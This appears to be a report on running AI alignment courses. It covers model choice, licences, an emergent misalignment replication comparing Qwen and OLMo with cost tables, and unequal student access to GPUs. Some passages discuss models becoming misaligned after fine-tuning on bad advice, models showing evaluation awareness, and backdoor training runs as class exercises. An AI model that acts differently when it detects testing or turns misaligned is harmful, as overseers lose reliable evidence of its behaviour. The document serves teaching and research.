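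A class can therefore use small models to practise probing for evaluation awareness, but it will find too few examples to study how that awareness affects a model's behaviour. Students need outputs from a stronger model to study this, and staff can buy those outputs once and share them.

### Licences, gated downloads and bans

The choice of a second family depends partly on its licence. According to the 2025 study of evaluation awareness, Microsoft released Phi-3 under the MIT licence, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models use Apache 2.0. Both are standard licences that allow almost any use. Gemma 3 comes under Google's own terms and Llama 3.1 under Meta's own licence, and users must request access to Llama 3.1 before downloading it. Terms can differ between sizes and versions, so the instructor should check the licence for the exact model.

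A gated download is a bigger obstacle for a class than for one researcher. If 60 students each have to request access, a few will forget or still be waiting for approval when they try to use the model in the first lab. Staff can make the request a graded task in the first week or choose an ungated model. They should read the licence before putting a gated model on a shared disk, since the licence may require each user to accept its terms.

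Some institutions restrict Chinese AI products. A ban on a company's app or hosted service addresses the risk of sending data to that company. A model running on the university's own machine sends nothing to its developer, but a broadly worded ban could still cover it. Instructors should get a written answer from the university on whether its rule covers local use before they build a course around Qwen or DeepSeek.

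Such a ban would make it hard for students in an alignment class to repeat many published experiments exactly. The only two open-weight models in which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment are Chinese, as are four of the six models that Li and colleagues studied. Students could still replicate emergent misalignment with Gemma, Llama or OLMo.

### What fully open models add

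Most open-weight developers publish the finished model and keep the training data private. OLMo's developers also release the data and many copies of the model saved during training, which lets students investigate where a behaviour came from.

The argument over random rewards shows why open training data is useful. To find out whether Qwen had seen MATH-500, researchers had to give it part of each problem and see whether it could supply the rest. With OLMo, students can search the training text for the problem itself. Shao and colleagues included OLMo partly because they hoped its open data would help others trace the origins of such behaviour.

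Searching all of a model's training data is a big job. The main training of the OLMo 2 model that Mao and colleagues studied covered about 3.9 trillion tokens, or nearly 16 TB of text at roughly 4 bytes per token. But the model's response to random rewards changed within the next 5 billion tokens, or about 20 GB. A class could use an ordinary computer to search a sample of that size for text that resembles the test problems.

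Saved copies also let students compare stages of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports at least weak signs of awareness in about 0.5 per cent of outputs from the base version of OLMo 3 7B, 3.7 per cent after fine-tuning on example answers, and 2.5 per cent after preference training. A student who found a similar jump could examine the training examples from that stage, which would be impossible if the developer published only the final version.

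OLMo has fewer sizes than Qwen and fewer ready-made tools than Gemma. It probably works better as a course's second model family than as its only one.

### One assignment on two families

The emergent misalignment replication for 60 students is easy to adapt, with good and bad advice as the two datasets. The new version uses two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 7-billion-parameter instruction-trained OLMo 2. Staff can run it in two ways, with the same prices and 50 per cent allowance as before.

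| | One family | Every group trains both | Half the groups train each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per group | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Runs for the class | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| Total cost | $286.80 | $573.60 | $286.80 |
| Cost per student | $4.78 | $9.56 | $4.78 |
| Bad-advice runs per family | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Splitting the groups is the better choice for most classes. The runs cost no more, and if every group uses different seeds, the class still gets 20 bad-advice runs for each family. Groups then pair up to compare results. Staff do have to test a second model in advance, which might take a day, and grade 800 answers from each untouched model, which costs about $2 in total.

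Both families should get the same examples in the same order, the same test questions and the same judge. The learning rate may have to differ, since a rate that suits one model can be too low for another. Each model also needs its own chat format. Students should record how well each model learned the bad advice, using examples held back from training. They should also score whether answers make sense, because a model damaged by training can look misaligned when it is only incoherent.

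Suppose the Qwen runs average 24 per cent misaligned answers and the OLMo runs 6 per cent. Students would need to rule out other explanations before concluding that OLMo is safer. If OLMo barely learned the bad advice, its learning rate was probably too low and the two models can't yet be compared. If Qwen gave 10 per cent misaligned answers before training, training added only 14 points. If the OLMo runs range from 0 to 25 per cent, a group with only two seeds could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

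A difference that survives these checks is a real result, but comparing two models can't show what caused it, because the developers used different data, different safety training and slightly different designs. Students could test one explanation by repeating the four runs on the version of OLMo from before its preference training, for about $10 without the allowance. Their report could conclude that bad medical advice misaligned this Qwen model much more than this OLMo model, but the experiment wouldn't support the broader claim that fine-tuning on bad advice makes language models dangerous.

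If the results from the two families agree, the students can be somewhat more confident, but both models are small and were trained on a lot of similar web text. As a third check, the students could download one of the larger misaligned models that Li and colleagues published and grade its answers, which requires no training.

I would not use two families every week.

In a lab, students can learn to train a probe or patch an activation just as well on one model as on several, and a second model would mostly add debugging. A second model is worth the extra effort when students have to draw a conclusion about language models in general.

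### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could run about ten standard exercises on one small model, including a probe, a refusal test, a patching experiment and an emergent misalignment run, and record the conclusion a student would draw from each. They would then repeat every exercise on five model families at three sizes, with several seeds, and on the largest open-weight models that a shared service can host. They could also run the exercises that need only model outputs on closed models. How often each conclusion held up would show which exercises are safe to teach on one family.

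A second experiment would have to measure the students. An instructor could randomly assign half the groups in a class to work with one model family and half to work with two, giving every group the same total number of runs. At the end of term, each student would read a new result from a single model and estimate the chance that it holds for three other models, which the staff had already tested. If the two-family students made more accurate estimates, the second family would be worth the extra work. If both halves did equally well, instructors could keep the simpler assignment and warn students about generalizing from one family.

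## Which students and institutions are left out

A course can add a second model family only if its students can run the first one, and some students can't. People disagree about how many.

Some people think free and shared computing has closed most of the gap between institutions. Colab is free, Kaggle offers about 30 free GPU hours a week, and national programmes give access to machines to colleges that could not afford to buy them. ACCESS counted 58,952 users with an allocation and 2,082 institutions served between September 2022 and June 2026.

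Critics reply that most of the benefit goes to people who already had good access to compute. Their universities have staff who know which machines exist, can apply to use them, and can get help when the software breaks.

### What researchers have to work with

For three weeks in April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics about their computing resources. They recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and 50 researchers at 35 institutions around the world replied. About 60 per cent were PhD students. The 19 questions covered which GPUs people could use, how much memory these had, how long a single project could use one, two, four or more of them, and how much the respondent could spend on cloud computing each month.

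The typical respondent could use about four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 per cent had no cloud budget. Two-thirds rated their access at 3 out of 5 or lower, although a 3 meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. At the extremes, a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s, while a professor at an American liberal arts college had only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s.

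Fifty volunteers is a small sample, and academics with no GPU were probably less likely to see the survey. The survey also had no questions about teaching.

Even so, a class can do a lot with four GPUs. The 60-student emergent misalignment exercise needs 80 one-hour runs, which would take four A100s 20 hours. The liberal arts college's desktop could also run it. An RTX 3090 has 24 GB of memory, enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA in small batches. Its advertised speed is a little under a quarter of an A100's, so each training run would take about 100 minutes instead of 23. All 80 would take the four cards about 33 hours, plus the time to generate the answers. A college without a cluster could therefore run the exercise over a long weekend, if somebody there knew how to set it up.

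*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, a newer survey of 229 first authors at 118 institutions, also reports a median of four GPUs per accepted paper. The mean was 46 because a few projects used enormous numbers. Published figures tend to be too low. The researchers compared 140 papers with their authors' own accounts and found that 46 per cent of those authors had used more GPUs than they disclosed. But the survey reached only people who had finished a paper, so it missed anyone who gave up because they lacked hardware.

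A country's wealth and hardware do not always show up in its published work. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact (2026)* identified the top fifth of language processing papers each year by reported GPU capacity. Of the papers involving China, 30.4 per cent were in that group, compared with less than 20 per cent of those involving Switzerland. Many of the Swiss papers may predate the country's national machine.

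### Who uses the national computers

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) has the best figures on shared machines in the United States. From 2014 to 2023, R1 universities, which do the most research and award the most doctorates, accounted for about 71 per cent of the national machines' users and roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

If the same split held for the current users, 146 R1 universities (the number in Allen and Taufer's spending analysis) would have about 287 users each, and the rest of the 2,082 institutions about nine each. The periods don't match, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a programme can reach nearly everywhere and still serve mainly the large universities.

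Some of the imbalance reflects demand, since R1 universities employ more people who need a supercomputer. Computing time follows research money quite closely. According to *Stony the Road We Trod*, in Issues in Science and Technology, universities outside the R1 group received 25 per cent of federal research spending in 2023, though they educate most of the people entering the science and engineering workforce. Access to the national machines seems to have reproduced this funding gap.

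Computing research spending also differs between states. Allen and Taufer compared R1 universities in states that qualify for EPSCoR, a federal programme for places that win relatively little research funding, with R1 universities elsewhere. Median spending was $6.1 million in the EPSCoR states and $14.9 million in the others. The comparison does not include smaller colleges.

All of these figures measure research, not teaching. The 80-run exercise with its 50 per cent allowance uses 120 GPU hours, which is very little compared with a research group's simulations. The totals would look the same whether small colleges were getting a fair share of computing time for classes or almost none.

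The best American evidence on compute for teaching is qualitative. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 roundtables that the Computing Research Association held with 202 experts from 130 colleges and universities and 12 companies and nonprofits. Forty-five of the experts discussed infrastructure. Instructors at universities with clusters complained that researchers use most of the capacity and classes compete for what is left. Colab was a common workaround, but participants thought it too weak for advanced projects. They also reported that undergraduates struggle to get time through ACCESS.

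The association chose people already involved in AI education, so it probably missed colleges that teach no AI. The report also gives quotations rather than counts. It is still good evidence that a university's hardware is a poor guide to what its students can use. An undergraduate at a rich university may have no more access to compute than one at a small college.

### Eligibility by country and institution

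Where a student lives matters more for some services than for others.

| Resource | Who can use it | Class outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Free Colab | People with a Google account, if their school allows it | Usually |
| Kaggle | People with a verified phone number | Usually |
| Colab Pro for Education | US students and staff who signed up before it closed | No |
| NDIF's hosted models | Education and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator | With a US collaborator |
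| NAIRR Classroom | Courses with all staff and students in the US | No |
| ACCESS class projects | Instructors at US institutions | No |
| Google Cloud teaching credits | Not-for-profit institutions in the US and listed countries | In listed countries |

The restriction on NDIF matters most for alignment, because a class without access has to find its own GPUs to study the internals of a large model. An instructor who works with an American researcher should ask NDIF whether that collaboration covers the students too.

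Companies often offer students free chatbot subscriptions in more countries than free GPU access. Google limited its free Colab Pro subscriptions to US institutions, and Swarthmore College's *Google Colab Free for Students and Faculty* (2026) still advertised them in January. Google offered its AI Pro plan free to students in Japan, Indonesia, Korea and Brazil as well as the United States, according to Android Central's *College students in US and beyond to get Google's AI Pro plan*. A chatbot subscription helps students debug code but does not let them probe a model.

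Google's credits for online cloud training are available in more countries, which in 2024 included Ethiopia, Ghana and Kenya but not Bangladesh. These credits pay for Google's own lessons, so they would not cover an alignment experiment.

Europe has plenty of public computing, but a class's access to it depends on the country and often on the university, as the German survey of clusters found. The European Union's shared supercomputers take applications from researchers in its member states. The eDIF pilot, Europe's version of NDIF, admitted only 16 researchers. India's government subsidises GPU time through its IndiaAI Mission. In both places, instructors should check whether a course can apply before planning around the hardware.

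AIMS, an African network of mathematics institutes, runs fully funded week-long workshops that train lecturers to teach AI. It has scheduled them in Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa. The programme's description lists labs and teaching practice but no computing time for the lecturers' own classes afterwards.

Hardware can be just as concentrated within a country. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet et al., 2025) counted 2,241 GPUs in the clusters of nine institutions, with about 74 per cent at four of them. The count did not include Australian universities with no large cluster. *Bangladesh's AI Readiness* (Sultana, Samad et al., 2026) found that two private universities, BRAC and North South, had far more resources than two public ones, the University of Dhaka and the national engineering university.

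### Barriers other than price

The emergent misalignment exercise costs $4.78 per student, which covers GPU rental, grading and the 50 per cent allowance. Many students could afford that but have no card that a foreign cloud company will accept. They don't need one if their university has an account, and as of 2024 Google did not require a card for its teaching credits. Kaggle requires a phone number instead, which excludes students who cannot receive the verification code.

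A school's own settings can also limit access. Google lets school administrators turn Colab on or off for everybody. The University of Dayton's *Google Colaboratory (Colab)* (2025) says that university accounts get only the free version and that the university cannot add paid time. A Dayton student who wanted to buy more time would need a personal account.

A slow connection causes less trouble if the student uses a hosted notebook. At 5 megabits per second, a 14 GB model takes more than six hours to download to a laptop. In Colab, the model downloads to Google's machine, and the student's connection carries little more than code and text. An 82 MB file of saved activations for a probing exercise takes about two minutes to download at the same speed. Unreliable connections are worse than slow ones because Colab shuts down idle sessions. *Beyond Automation (2025)* names inconsistent broadband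 and a lack of modern devices as obstacles in much of the Global South. Participants in the American roundtables said that some of their students arrive at college without a computer or internet access.

Blind students face a further problem, since nobody at the roundtables seemed confident that AI tools work well with screen readers. Reddi's *TinyTorch* (2026) addresses this with text-based diagrams, and other courses could easily do the same.

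Getting time on a public machine takes knowledge that small colleges often lack. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) summarizes an NSF workshop whose participants thought many AI researchers did not know about the national machines. The participants also noted that colleges with only one or two AI specialists usually have nobody to coach them. Sandra Gesing of the US Research Software Engineers Association says in Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation* that newcomers cannot tell which resource to try first. The smallest ACCESS application is short, so learning that it exists is probably harder than writing it.

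Instructors also need time. A professor with teaching assistants can manage the estimated 20 hours it takes to arrange a class on a public machine, but some roundtable participants came from departments with three or four people to cover the subject, and many updated their courses at weekends or over the summer without extra pay. Allen and Taufer make the same point about research grants, which take the most time at institutions with the least administrative help.

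Technical staff are scarce even at universities that own GPUs. Cowit and colleagues heard that companies hire these staff away, leaving a department to rely on one person or on a professor who does the work unpaid. In many research groups, graduate students maintain the machines. A small college that received free GPUs might have nobody to install them.

The shortage of people may well be the larger problem. Cowit and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 95 per cent of 56 large computing departments named a lack of available faculty as the top obstacle to teaching more AI. In an older survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more than 400 AI researchers put talent ahead of computing as a limit on their choice of projects.

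The Bangladeshi interviews support the same conclusion. One student described a degree in which they derived backpropagation, the method for calculating gradients, by hand but never trained a model. Sultana and colleagues blame the lack of GPUs, and teachers there described computers too old for current software. But a student can train a small network on an old laptop, so the syllabus must have been part of the problem. The study reports 59 interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each but only about six hours of recordings, so much of its evidence must come from notes.

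Students can also be left out within a university. Some interviewees in Bangladesh said that entry to AI research groups depended on connections and first-year grades. If those groups control the good machines, students who don't get into one can't use the machines either.

### NAIRR and ACCESS after 2026

The supply of compute in the United States is changing, but it is not yet clear whether small colleges will benefit. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. One of them, Hongbo Zhang of Middle Tennessee State University, used a Pittsburgh supercomputer for a robotics project that was too large for the campus machines. But the total does not separate classes from research teams or small colleges from large universities.

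Government Executive (2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026. NSF is now making it permanent, and in September it awarded $35 million over five years for the NAIRR Operations Center. The center will build a single national portal and offer training and user support, which should help instructors who do not know where to start.

The award will not buy any GPUs, because the money covers operations and coordination but not hardware or research, according to Grantexec's summary of the call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. When the National Science Foundation (NSF) published the call in 2025, Congress had not authorized a full-scale NAIRR, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. If applying becomes easier but no machines are added, queues could grow longer.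 Regional centres might add some capacity, since NSF's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* describes a programme of state and regional hubs that will expand access to computing.

ACCESS is less certain because its current NSF award ends in 2027, and Allen and Taufer describe the national programmes as in transition. An instructor planning a course for autumn 2027 should find out which programme will be taking applications by then and prepare a Kaggle version of each exercise.

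### Two students, one term

Suppose one student attends a well-funded research university in the United States, where the course gives each student 40 hours on an A100, access to NDIF and some money for APIs. Another student attends a college without a cluster in another country, and has a laptop, a steady internet connection and a phone number that Kaggle accepts, but no budget.

| Project | Student at the US university | Student at the college without a cluster |
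|---|---|---|
| Four emergent misalignment runs at 7 billion parameters | About 4 hours on an A100 | Under 8 hours of training on a T4, within one week's Kaggle quota |
| Patching activations in an 8-billion-parameter model | NDIF or the A100 | Kaggle, with the model split between two T4s |
| Patching activations in a 70-billion-parameter model | NDIF, free | Two rented A100s at $2.78 an hour, or a US collaborator |
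| 175 backdoor runs at 8 billion parameters | More than the 40 hours, so extra time or about $243 | About eleven weeks of Kaggle quota |
| Comparing seven commercial models on 4,410 prompts | About $46 in API fees | Answers that another class has saved |

The second student can do more total computation than the first. Kaggle's quota comes to 450 hours over a 15-week term. At the speeds assumed earlier, one T4 does as much arithmetic in that time as an A100 does in about 94 hours, which is more than twice what the first student gets. Few students would use the whole quota every week, but even half of it would exceed the first student's allowance.

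The two students are fairly close on weekly exercises, which supports the optimists. The gap is wider for large models, commercial models and projects that need many runs in a short time. It also depends on access to Kaggle. If the second student cannot verify a phone number and has only free Colab, the 7-billion-parameter run has to fit into about an hour, and most of the larger projects are no longer feasible.

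The two students may differ more in the help they can get than in their hardware. NYU's students could take technical problems to office hours or a busy forum. The student abroad might have a lecturer who has never run the experiment, and have to solve similar problems alone. However, the American student gets the 40 hours only if the university sets them aside for teaching, and the roundtables suggest that many universities do not.

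### Measuring the gap in coursework

Nobody has good figures on which students and institutions are left out. Much of Allen and Taufer's account of research spending relies on a survey that covers only departments that award PhDs. Ghahramani, Kramer and von Oehsen (2024) describe a working group that formed because data on computing at under-resourced American institutions did not exist.

The ACCESS records would be an easy place to start. White, DeLeon and colleagues have already analysed ten years of allocations and users. Someone could select the class projects and count the students and GPU hours for each type of institution. They would need to use the same list of R1 universities throughout, because a rule change recently added 41 to the group. Otherwise the R1 share could rise even if every university's computing time stayed the same.

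Usage records leave out everyone who never applied. To include them, researchers would have to sample from a full list of colleges in several countries, including colleges that teach no AI. They could ask instructors how many GPU hours each enrolled student gets, how much memory the GPUs have, how long jobs wait before a deadline and which assignments they dropped. Students could report whether they have a usable payment card, phone, computer and internet connection.

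GPU access should be measured per enrolled student rather than per user, because a university could improve its per-user ratio by giving fewer people accounts. Kitaeff and colleagues found a seemingly generous average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users at the Australian institutions.

An experiment could also test whether students lack hardware or help. Fifty colleges without clusters could teach the same three exercises: a probe, a patching experiment and the emergent misalignment replication. Half, chosen at random, would receive $500 in GPU credit, enough for about 360 hours on an A100. The rest would receive 20 hours of a teaching assistant's time, which costs the same at $25 an hour. Researchers would compare how many students in each group finished the exercises and how many hours they spent setting up accounts and software.
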